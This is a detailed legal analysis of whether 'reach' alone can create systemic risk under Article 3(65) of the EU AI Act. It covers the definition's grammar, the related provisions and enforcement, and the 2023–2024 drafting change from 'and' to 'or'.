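# Market reach and the word "or" in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk

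## The definition of systemic risk and the rules that depend on it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has two main sets of rules. The first covers AI systems and is stricter for riskier systems. The second covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and varies with the models' capabilities. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on these models to the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

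The heaviest duties on the second track fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk and names "reach" as one of the causes. The Act does not define reach. Here, as in ordinary use, it means how many people and businesses in the Union use a model, directly or through products that contain it. In the definition, "reach" is followed by "or" and then a list of harms. No court appears to have ruled on whether a model's popularity can therefore make it a systemic risk without any harm from the list.

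### The parts of Article 3(65)

The sentence contains three conditions, and the middle one names two causes. The text in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, divides like this:

| Part | Words of Article 3(65) |
|---|---|
| Specificity condition | "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" |
| Impact condition | "having a significant impact on the Union market" |
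| Reach limb (first cause of the impact) | "due to their reach" |
| Negative-effects limb (second cause) | "or due to actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on five interests |
| Propagation condition | "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain" |

The five interests are public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The pieces can be connected grammatically in more than one way, so the names only mark each piece's position.

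All of these conditions describe a "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. The definitions in Article 3 apply to the whole Act, so this meaning also applies in Article 3(65) and limits any argument based on reach. Even if half of Europe used a model, it would pose no risk under this definition if it could harm nobody.

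Article 3(2) does not specify what kinds of harm count. Article 3(49), by contrast, defines a "serious incident" through a closed list: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lost income for businesses that depend on a model would seem to qualify as harm under Article 3(2), although it is not obviously an effect on any of the five interests. If the reach limb adds anything to the definition of systemic risk, it probably adds harms of this sort.

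The specificity condition depends on two further definitions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one of "significant generality" that performs many distinct tasks competently and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before their market launch. In practice, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on real numbers) and it can generate language, according to the Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

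The Act also distinguishes a model from the product around it. Article 3(66) uses a separate term, "general-purpose AI system", for an application built on a model, such as ChatGPT. Systemic risk attaches to the model, so anyone who cites a chatbot's user numbers as evidence of reach still has to show why the system's users count as the model's.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities at least equal to those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model that met this threshold in 2024 can fall below it by 2026 without changing, because competitors have overtaken it, even though its user base may well have grown. A model can therefore have wide reach without high-impact capabilities, and the specificity condition ties systemic risk to the capabilities. A risk common to all popular software, such as an outage that leaves customers stranded, also fits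 the words "specific to" poorly, even when the software is a frontier model.

The impact condition is looser. Article 3 does not define "Union market", but Article 3(10) treats supplying a model for distribution or use in a commercial activity as making it available on that market, whether or not anybody pays. A free model can therefore have a market impact. Article 3 also gives no figure for "significant" and no numerical test for reach, although it has one for breadth in Article 3(61), where one form of "widespread infringement" must be committed by the same operator in at least three Member States.

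The propagation condition concerns how a risk spreads through the value chain. The Act does not define "value chain" either, but Article 3(68) shows what the drafters had in mind, because it describes a "downstream provider" as a company that integrates a model into its own system. For example, if hundreds of firms build products on one developer's model, a flaw in the model turns up in all of them. The condition overlaps with reach, but a model with few users today can still satisfy it, because the risk only has to be capable of spreading. The value chain may also be very short even when a model has millions of users, if they all use it through a single app.

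### How Article 51 classifies models, and what follows

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, and Article 51 sets out two ways a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having it. Article 51 does not repeat the definition.

The first way a model can fall into the category is by having high-impact capabilities, which are evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the working threshold for a general-purpose model. In late 2024, training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies built such models, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The provider should notify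 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. This deadline appears in recital 112, which is reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

The threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities is fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute, but Article 3(64) defines those capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. A model can now pass it and still be well short of the most advanced, so passing it has become weaker evidence of the capabilities Article 3(64) describes.

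The second route is designation by the Commission, which may decide, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the first route. The Commission must have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, which include reach. No compute threshold limits this power. Only the words "an impact" could bring a popular but less capable model into the category, and they are hard to reconcile with a definition that ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities.

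According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks these may pose. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. SAIG's guide for providers summarises these duties.

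The definition matters even for a provider whose classification nobody disputes, because the duty to assess and mitigate covers *systemic* risks, as defined in Article 3(65). If market reach alone can satisfy the definition, a provider has to look for market-wide dangers that touch neither health nor rights; otherwise, it may leave them out. Systemic risk also matters after designation, because a provider may ask the Commission, at the earliest six months after the decision, to reassess whether its model still presents systemic risks under the Annex XIII criteria. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

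### Who enforces the rules

The Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It works through the AI Office, which is not legally separate for this purpose because, under Article 3(47), references to the Office are references to the Commission.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate a provider, order corrective measures or impose fines (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Those powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require measures to reduce risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The lack of case law on the reach limb is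 unsurprising after so short a period of enforcement, and it is weak evidence of whether the argument is good.

### The text in force in December 2026

The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. The regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems, prohibits systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and simplifies paperwork for smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

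The amendment does not change Article 3(65). In the European Union's English text, it rewrites point 14 of Article 3, on safety components, and adds two points defining small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. The Spanish version, the European Union's *Reglamento (UE) 2026/1744 del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2026), lists all 43 amending points, and none of them changes Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII.

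Recital 32 of the same regulation explains that the Commission should oversee AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines because of those services' reach ("alcance" in Spanish), impact and potential to cause large-scale societal harm. The drafters treated reach and potential for harm as separate considerations and relied on both. The recital concerns another provision, so it is at most weak evidence of what Article 3(65) means.

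The Commission can use a delegated act to change or supplement details of a law when that law gives it the power to do so. Article 97 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, lists these powers. They include powers to change the thresholds in Article 51 and the criteria in Annex XIII, but no power to change Article 3, which contains the definition of systemic risk. The Commission could therefore raise the compute threshold or refine the criteria by itself, but changing the substance of the definition would need new legislation.

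The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold or the criteria so far. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had called for one.

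A corrigendum formally corrects errors in a published act, often in only one language version. Whether one has changed Article 3(65), Article 51 or Annex XIII has not been confirmed, so anyone relying on the exact words of one language version should check first.

### Two meanings of "reach alone"

People who ask whether reach alone is enough may have either of two questions in mind.

One question is whether reach alone can make a risk systemic, without any harm to the listed interests. For example, thousands of European firms might rely on a frontier model for work that no weaker model can do. Its provider could abruptly raise prices or withdraw it, at great cost to those firms, even if nobody could point to a foreseeable effect on health, safety, security or rights. That would be harm under Article 3(2), and it would be tied to capabilities that only a frontier model has. Whether the risk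 is systemic would then depend on how the "or" between the two limbs is read. The dispute is somewhat narrower than it looks, because the last of the five interests, society as a whole, is vague enough to cover a good deal of economic damage.

The second question is whether reach can be enough when a model lacks frontier capabilities. An example is an older, cheaper model, far behind the best, that is built into office software across the Union. Even if "or" makes reach a fully independent ground, that applies only to how the impact on the market may arise. The risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. However, Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for having an equivalent impact. A lawyer could answer yes to the first question and no to the second without contradiction.

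## The English sentence and its possible readings

The English sentence in Article 3(65) is grammatically ambiguous, and whether reach can make a risk systemic without harm to a listed interest depends partly on how it is read. A reader has to decide what "having" and "that can be propagated" describe, whose reach "their" refers to, and what "or" joins. English participles and relative pronouns look the same whatever noun they belong to, so their form gives little indication of which one that is. German and Spanish mark more of these links.

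The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the drafting manual of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, requires the grammatical relationship between the parts of a sentence to be clear. Its example of bad drafting is "public parks and hospitals", which leaves it unclear whether the hospitals are also public. Article 3(65) contains four ambiguities of this kind.

### What "having" describes, and whose reach counts

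Official publications have applied the phrase "having a significant impact on the Union market" to each of the three nouns that come before it: the risk, the high-impact capabilities and the models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a rulebook that independent experts wrote for model providers, applies it to the risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* applies it to the model, which could affect the market "due to its reach or potential negative effects". The Commission's questions and answers on the Code, which were last updated in July 2026, seem to apply it to the capabilities. None of the three publications settles the point, because the Code is voluntary and the two Commission texts are summaries for general readers, but together they show that the phrase is ambiguous.

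The choice matters because a model can affect the market without causing harm. For example, a frontier model that halves the price of translation across Europe changes the market through its reach and benefits its customers. If "having" describes the models, the lower price satisfies the impact condition, and the requirement of danger comes separately from the word "risk". If "having" describes the risk, the harm itself must cause the market impact, and the benefits are irrelevant.

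"Having" more naturally describes "risk". The sentence defines a kind of risk, and a comma separates "having" from "models", the nearest noun. Readers have to take "having" to mean "that would have", since a risk has no such impact until the harm occurs, but they can easily do that.

The plural "their" cannot refer to "a risk". It could refer to the capabilities or the models, but the models make better sense because people and businesses use models. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* also contains the phrase "model reach". Reading "their" as the models slightly weakens the case for attaching "having" to the risk, because the sentence would then move from the risk's impact to the models' reach without naming the models again, which is clumsy but grammatical.

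The plural might also mean that the reach of several models counts together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes failures that hit many models at once because developers used similar training data or architectures. Such a failure could be widespread even if no single model had many users. But this is probably too much to infer from one pronoun. Definitions often use the plural for any member of a class, and the Commission's FAQ uses the singular "its reach".

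### What "or" joins

On the *narrow scope* reading, a risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, and "or" joins two possible causes of that impact, the models' reach and negative effects on the listed interests. On the *wide scope* reading, "or" joins two separate ways to qualify. A risk qualifies if it has a significant impact on the market because of the models' reach, or if it involves negative effects on a listed interest, whether or not it affects the market.

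An ordinary phrase with the same structure shows which reading is more natural: "a strike having a serious effect on shops due to its length, or due to late deliveries". Most readers would take the length and the late deliveries as two explanations of the effect on shops. Few would think the phrase also covers a strike with late deliveries but no effect on shops.

The repeated "due to" produces this result by creating two matching phrases that each explain why the market impact occurs. On the wide scope, the second phrase would have to describe a risk that is "due to" negative effects on health or rights. That reverses cause and consequence, because the risk is a risk of those effects. A drafter who wanted the wide scope could have written "or having" before the negative effects. The wording in the Commission's FAQ also follows the narrow scope, with reach and negative effects as two causes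 of one impact.

The punctuation is less helpful because it fits both scopes. The comma before "or" gives some support to the wide scope, since it suggests a larger break than a list of two causes needs. However, the European Commission's *English Style Guide* (2023) allows a pair of commas around an added phrase if the sentence remains complete without it. Without the whole negative-effects limb, Article 3(65) still describes a risk with a market impact due to reach that can spread along the value chain. The commas therefore fit the narrow scope too, with the negative effects as an inserted second cause. The style guide is not law, and a text that three institutions negotiated may not follow it.

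The table shows what someone would have to prove on each reading, depending on which limb they rely on. It assumes that the propagation condition applies to both limbs.

| Reading | Limb relied on | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Impact on the Union market | Harm to a listed interest | Can spread along the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Reach | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
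| Narrow scope | Negative effects | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Wide scope | Reach | Required | Required | Not required | Required |
| Wide scope | Negative effects | Required | Not required | Required | Required |

The two rows for reach are identical, so the scope of "or" makes no difference to a case based on reach. It decides only whether someone who relies on a listed harm, such as mass discrimination, must also prove a market impact. To reject a case based on reach for lack of a listed harm, a court would have to read "or" as "and". Nothing in the English sentence suggests that reading, although the drafts and the other language versions might.

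The specificity condition also applies in both rows. An even wider reading would make "or" introduce an alternative to everything before it, including the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". That would free only the negative-effects limb from the condition. The reach limb remains subject to the condition however "or" is read, because the two appear together before "or".

### What "can be propagated"

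The final words, "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", could describe the risk, its impact or the negative effects. The verb "can" does not settle which, because it has the same form in the singular and the plural. If the words describe only the negative effects, which are the nearest candidate, a risk based on reach would not have to satisfy the propagation condition.

The comma before "that" is evidence against reading the clause it introduces as a description of the negative effects. Under the style guide, a clause introduced by "that" identifies which thing the writer means and takes no comma. Either the drafters broke this rule, or the comma closes the inserted phrase about negative effects. If it closes the phrase, the clause must describe something outside it, either the risk or the impact.

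In the Code of Practice, "that can be propagated" describes the impact ("Said impact can be propagated"). Hacker and colleagues apply the phrase to the risk, but they quote Article 3(65) with an extra "and" before it, which makes the link look clearer than it is in the official text. The choice hardly matters for a case based on reach, since the condition applies either way.

### Reach without any harm

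Suppose a frontier model has tens of millions of users in the Union, directly or through other products, and nobody can name any harm it might foreseeably cause. The model's reach does not by itself create a systemic risk, although a literal reading of the table might suggest that it does, since the reach limb does not require harm to a listed interest. A systemic risk is still a *risk*, which under Article 3(2) requires a possible harm, and wide use is not itself a harm.

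Although "systemic risk" is a separate term with its own definition, that definition begins with the words "a risk", so it includes the general term and adds to it. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, also reads "systemic" as qualifying the basic definition of risk. Palumbo thinks systemic risk is a concept of its own, covering damage to whole social systems as well as to individuals, but damage of some kind remains part of it.

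Reach still affects how large a risk is. If a faulty answer costs each user €5, a thousand users lose €5,000 and fifty million lose €250 million. This is consistent with Recital 110, under which systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". A risk has to exist before reach can increase it. The European Commission, citing Article 3(65), also describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm" in a general set of questions and answers.

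The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, uses reach alone to determine who must assess systemic risks. The duty applies to platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Reach is not itself one of the risks, which, as Hacker and colleagues explain, include illegal content, damage to elections and violations of fundamental rights. Article 3(65) of the AI Act has no such user threshold, and it defines the risk rather than the companies that must look for it.

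Some summaries of the clause obscure this point. Carey (2025) writes in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risks arise either from a model's broad influence or from its potential to cause actual harm to health, safety, rights and so on. Taken literally, the first alternative would allow a risk without harm, which Article 3(2) excludes. Carey was introducing the concept and may not have intended such a strict division.

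### Why the reach limb should add something

A provider might go further and argue that every systemic risk requires harm to one of the five listed interests. But the words "due to their reach, or" would then have no effect, since deleting them would not change the outcome of any case.

Lawyers generally prefer an interpretation that gives each part of a rule its own effect. The Joint Practical Guide gives this some support by telling drafters to avoid unnecessary elements. If the Act's drafters followed that advice, the reach limb must cover something that the negative-effects limb does not.

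The argument has limits, since drafters do not always follow the advice. The guide discusses ambiguous wording that negotiators use to settle a disagreement, and warns that the Court of Justice may interpret unclear provisions restrictively. A provider could use this to argue for a narrow reach limb. But even a restrictive interpretation normally leaves a phrase with some meaning, and requiring a listed harm every time would leave the reach limb with none. The idle-words argument is good but not conclusive evidence that the reach limb matters.

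The same argument counts against the idea that reach requires no harm at all, because the word "risk" would then add nothing. Giving the reach limb its own role does not make the negative-effects limb redundant. Palumbo points out that a model with few customers can still create systemic risk, because the definition refers to high-impact capabilities. Such a model might help somebody build a weapon, and its provider could not avoid the definition by pointing to low user numbers.

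### Harms outside the list

These arguments leave a middle reading as the most convincing. Article 3(2) still requires a harm, but under the reach limb that harm need not affect any of the five interests, so it could be, most obviously, economic loss.

For example, a frontier model might go offline for three days, leaving online shops, accountants and software companies across the Union unable to serve their customers. Their lost income is a harm. The impact on the market is significant because so many businesses use the model; the same failure in an obscure model would cost very little. The failure also spreads along the value chain, since every product built on the model stops working. It need not harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

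Recital 110 gives this reading some support. It introduces its examples of systemic risks with "include, but are not limited to", so the legislature did not regard them as complete. Article 3(49) also lists serious harm to property as a serious incident, which means the Act covers harms beyond the five interests. But neither provision mentions lost sales, and a recital cannot add a category that the article excludes.

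How much the middle reading adds depends on how broad the listed interests are. Recital 110 mentions economic security and disruptions of critical sectors, and the Code of Practice treats both as examples within the five types of risk. An outage that stopped payments or hospital work would therefore probably fall under the negative-effects limb anyway. Palumbo goes further and argues that "society as a whole" is so vague that the list may be open in practice, even though the definition looks like a closed list.

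The more a court includes in "society as a whole", the fewer harms depend on the reach limb. Those that still do are mainly widespread commercial losses that do not threaten the economy, such as lost sales, a sudden price rise, or the cost of rebuilding products after a provider withdraws a model. A court might well call a large enough loss of this kind a harm to society and never need to decide what the reach limb means.

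The specificity condition is a bigger obstacle for the middle reading, because any online software can suffer an outage. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible meanings of "specific to", and the outage comes out differently under each:

- **By category:** the type of risk must be absent from less advanced models. An outage would never qualify. Very little else would either, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
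- **By degree:** the type of risk may exist elsewhere, but the combination of probability and severity must be significantly higher for the most advanced models. Some outages would qualify.
- **By presence:** the capability behind the risk must be present in the most advanced models, even if weaker models share it. Most outages would qualify, because ordinary text generation would be enough.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open rule, but they conclude that the test by degree fits the law best. Risk under Article 3(2) is a matter of degree, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. The test by presence also fits Article 51 badly, since benchmarks and a compute threshold make sense only if high-impact capabilities are unusual. These are good reasons, and the test by degree also makes the condition workable.

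It divides the customers affected by the outage into two groups. A company that uses the model to summarise emails can switch to a cheaper one within the hour, so its loss has little to do with frontier capabilities. A company that relies on the model for work no weaker model can do loses more because the capabilities are rare, and only this second kind of loss supports a finding of systemic risk. The Commission would therefore need evidence of how customers use the model and what they could replace it with, which a count of users would not provide.

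Reach might also help satisfy the specificity condition. In their discussion of discrimination, Hacker and colleagues suggest that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so biased output from these models does more damage. This may be true of some models but is a weak general argument, because price and distribution also determine how widely people use a model. An older model that comes free with office software may have far more users than the newest one.

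Their discussion of hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, shows how a widespread harm can fail the condition. They cite rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and conclude from this and other research that the problem declines as models advance. The problem may still do great damage, but it is hardly specific to the most advanced models. They see at most "a narrow road" to treating it as a systemic risk, for example because better models make false statements more convincing.

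The middle reading could also affect which models fall into the category. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities should not be enough under Article 51 unless the model also presents a risk that meets Article 3(65). Otherwise, a frontier model with near-perfect safeguards would count as dangerous. The Commission's FAQ partly supports this view, because a provider that meets the compute threshold may argue that its model does not present systemic risks "for other reasons". If commercial dependence can itself be a systemic risk, that argument becomes harder to win, because safeguards against misuse do not help companies that cannot work when the model is unavailable.

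### Why some scholars leave reach out

Academic summaries of Article 3(65) disagree on whether reach is part of the definition. Palumbo and Carey both present reach as an alternative to negative effects. Hacker and colleagues leave it out and reduce the definition to three elements: the risk is significant for an interest such as public health or fundamental rights, is specific to high-impact capabilities, and can spread along the value chain.

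They do mention reach later, when they compare the AI Act with the Digital Services Act. They say both laws have an "element of reach", which in the AI Act is the requirement that a risk can spread down the value chain. This merges the reach limb with the propagation condition. The two overlap, but if they were the same, the definition would list reach as an optional cause of the market impact and then require it in every case.

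*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on a biological AI model, also omits both reach and market impact from the definition. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk and colleagues, 2024) quotes the clause in full, but its literature search included terms for large-scale harms.

These omissions are weak evidence that the reach limb has no independent effect, because anyone writing about biological weapons or discrimination is already describing harm to a listed interest and does not need to rely on reach. Still, the disagreement means that neither side can claim a settled academic view.

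### What counts as an impact on the Union market

On the narrow scope, every systemic risk, including a risk to health or fundamental rights, must have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues accept that a separate market impact must be shown, but they regard the requirement as a mistake because discrimination or disinformation can be very serious without an obvious effect on markets.

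They consider two meanings of "Union market". In the purely economic sense, it covers commercial interests, so an impact would mean a change in things like prices, sales or competition. The Act's legal basis supports this reading, because Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. The Act's origins in product safety law also support it.

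Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader sense of the Union market, as a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights among its foundations, so damage to those rights can count as damage to the market. They give three reasons. Article 3(65) refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights. The Act covers much more than trade, as the list of high-risk uses in Annex III shows. And Article 1(1) includes the protection of fundamental rights among the Act's aims.

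The argument from the Act's aims is the strongest of these. It would be odd if the Commission had to ignore discrimination against millions of people until someone had measured its economic cost. The argument from "due to" is weaker, as they partly concede when they call the wording inconclusive. If negative effects on rights *cause* the market impact, the effects and the impact are presumably different things. The broad sense nearly makes them the same, leaving very little of the separate market impact that Hacker and colleagues say someone must show.

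Articles 3(9) and 3(10) also support the economic sense, because they use "Union market" for the place where companies supply AI systems and models in the course of a commercial activity. A reader would expect the phrase to have the same meaning in Article 3(65), especially since the Joint Practical Guide tells drafters not to use different expressions for the same idea.

In practice, the economic sense may exclude less than Hacker and colleagues fear. When they apply the definition to discrimination, they describe economic effects on the market: biased hiring tools keep workers out of suitable jobs, and biased credit scoring makes it harder for some groups to borrow. Most harms large enough to count as systemic will have effects like these. The economic sense therefore seems the better reading of the words, and it would still cover most serious harms to rights.

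Palumbo reaches a similar practical result by different reasoning. The Digital Services Act refers to systemic risks "in the Union" without mentioning the market, but like the AI Act, it is based on Article 114. Palumbo suggests that the different wording may therefore make no real difference, because large societal risks affect the internal market indirectly. Hacker and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. Because the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis but does not require a market impact, they treat the requirement in the AI Act as a real additional limit. Their inference is more faithful to the text, because Palumbo's would make the words "on the Union market" almost redundant.

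The economic sense also suits the reach limb best. A widely used model can disrupt prices, supply and competition if it fails or is withdrawn, and that is a market impact in the ordinary meaning of the words. In the broad sense, market impact would already include harm to rights, so the two limbs would largely overlap.

Hacker and colleagues recommend that guidelines or a new recital adopt the broad sense for now, and that the legislature eventually delete the market impact from Article 3(65). They believe the negative effects on the five interests, together with the other conditions, would be a sufficient filter. They do not discuss what would happen to the reach limb, but "due to their reach" gives the cause of the market impact and would serve no purpose if that impact were deleted. Widespread commercial losses would then count only if a court treated them as harm to society as a whole.

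## The drafts of 2023 and 2024 and the arrival of "or"

In January 2024, after the political negotiations had ended, the draft definition still required both a market impact due to reach *and* negative effects on the listed interests. The word "or" replaced "and" between 2 February 2024 and the European Parliament's vote on 13 March. Neither the Parliament nor the Council appears to have published an explanation.

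Three documents from the Council of the European Union show most of the history. *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) contains a compromise proposal by the Council's presidency. *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) sets out the text after the political deal, and *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2024) reproduces the text Parliament adopted.

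| Date | Text | Market impact and reach | Negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Presidency proposal | Not in the definition | "serious negative impact on products, capital and services and the society as a whole" |
| 26 January 2024 | Text after the political deal | Impact on the "internal market", "due to its reach" | Joined by "and with": required as well |
| 2 February 2024 | Provisional agreement sent to Parliament committees | As in January | As in January |
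| 13 March 2024 | Parliament's position | Impact on the "Union market", "due to their reach" | Joined by "or due to": an alternative cause of the impact |
| 12 July 2024 | Official Journal | As in March | As in March |

### Reach as a separate test

The European Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), treated large models differently from the final Act. It added an Article 28b, which set requirements for "foundation models", then a common name for general-purpose models. The Council's account of this approach mentions neither systemic risk nor reach.

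Both appear in the presidency proposal of 28 November 2023, but in different places. The proposal defined "systemic risk at Union level" by potential damage and did not mention reach. A separate article on classification then gave three ways for a model to enter the category:

- It has high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute.
- It has a significant impact on the internal market "due to its reach", presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.
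- The AI Office decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Under the second rule, a popular model could enter the category without frontier capabilities. The proposal was inconsistent, because it also defined a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as a model *with* high-impact capabilities.

Even then, reach was only an indicator of risk. A provider that passed the user threshold could still argue that its model, exceptionally, presented no systemic risks, and if the argument succeeded, the model stayed out of the category. The drafters evidently thought a model could have thousands of business customers without being dangerous.

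### How reach moved into the definition

On 6 to 8 December 2023, the Parliament and the Council settled the political questions at the last trilogue, a closed negotiation that also involves the Commission. The deal dropped market reach as a separate route to classification. According to the Council's January summary, classification would "initially depend on the capability", measured by a compute threshold of 10^25 or assessed in a Commission decision. The number of business users became one of the criteria for that decision.

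Although that route was abandoned, its phrase "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which had been a test for models in November, was part of the definition of systemic risk in January. This change was probably made in the December deal, because the Council describes the January technical work as aligning the recitals with articles already agreed.

In November, "its reach" plainly meant the model's reach, since the sentence was about a model. In January the same words appeared in a sentence about "a risk", so "its" seemed to refer to the risk. The change to "their" in March looks like a correction, and it supports reading the final text as referring to the models' reach.

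The drafting history is less clear about what "having a significant impact" describes. In November the model had the impact, which favours reading the phrase as describing the models. But the January sentence describes a risk "having" an impact "and with" negative effects, so both phrases seem to describe the risk. The drafters may have moved the phrase without considering what it would now describe.

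The November definition also bears on whether commercial losses count. It expressly covered damage to "products, capital and services", words that resemble the EU treaties' description of the internal market as an area of free movement for goods, persons, services and capital. A condition about the internal market later replaced those words. This suggests that economic damage was part of the idea of systemic risk from an early stage, and it supports reading "Union market" in an economic sense.

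A provider could draw the opposite conclusion, because the negotiators removed an express reference to economic damage and added a list of interests that does not include it. This is the better argument for the January text, which required every systemic risk to involve a listed interest. It is much weaker for the final text, where "or" makes market impact due to reach a separate ground for systemic risk.

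### What "and with" would have required

The January wording had the same specificity and propagation conditions as the final Act, but it clearly required a risk to have both a significant market impact due to reach and negative effects on a listed interest. An outage that only cost firms sales would therefore not have qualified.

The same wording also excluded some very dangerous models. Suppose a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon, but only a few hundred researchers used it. The model clearly could harm public health, but with so few users, the risk would not have a market impact *due to its reach*. That fits badly with the rest of the deal, which classified models mainly by capability and set a compute threshold that applies regardless of the number of users.

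The need to cover dangerous models with few users was therefore a good reason to revise the January wording, but it didn't extend to popular models that harm no listed interest. "Or" solves the problem by letting negative effects count without reach, but it also lets reach count without those effects. Someone who wanted only the first change might have written "or" without thinking much about the second. This motive is plausible, but no known document shows that anybody reasoned this way.

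### Six weeks in early 2024

The member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 2 February, and a source spoke of few last-minute changes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The same day, the provisional agreement went to the two responsible Parliament committees for a single vote. A Spanish machine translation of it, the European Parliament's *Acuerdo provisional resultante de las negociaciones interinstitucionales* (2024), has "y con" ("and with") before the mention of negative effects. Machine translation is unreliable on nuance, but it is unlikely to have turned "or due to" into "and with".

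The Parliament adopted its position on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) records. Members voted on the only amendment tabled, a compromise covering the whole Act. In the amendment's definition of systemic risk, "or due to" had replaced "and with", "their" had replaced "its", and "Union market" had replaced "internal market". The defined term no longer included the words "at Union level".

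### A deliberate change or an editorial one

Lawyer-linguists, the EU institutions' legal editors, check a text for clarity and consistency across languages once the negotiators have agreed on it. They are not supposed to alter its substance. The Council agreed to the January text "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists", so everyone expected changes of wording. The Council's note on the March vote described the Parliament's position as reflecting what the institutions had already agreed. If the negotiators had reopened the definition of systemic risk in the meantime, the note would probably have mentioned it.

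A comparison of the January and March texts gives stronger evidence of editing. At least four other definitions in Article 3 changed from "and" to "or" in the same weeks:

| Definition | January 2024 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive operational data | "investigation and prosecution" | "investigation or prosecution" |
| National competent authority | "the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority" | "a notifying authority or a market surveillance authority" |
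| Serious incident | "management and operation" | "management or operation" |
| General-purpose AI model | "development and prototyping activities" | "development or prototyping activities" |

Someone was apparently going through the definitions and changing loose uses of "and" to "or". In most of these cases the drafters had probably meant "or". For example, police data about an investigation is sensitive even if it has nothing to do with a prosecution. But in the definition of systemic risk, the same edit turned two conditions that both had to be met into alternatives. An editor working through dozens of definitions could easily have missed the difference.

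However, the editor changed the role of the negative effects as well as the conjunction. In January they were a feature of the risk ("with ... negative effects"), but in March they were a cause of the market impact ("due to ... negative effects"). That required rebuilding the sentence, so the change was unlikely to be accidental. Whoever made it presumably thought about how reach and negative effects relate.

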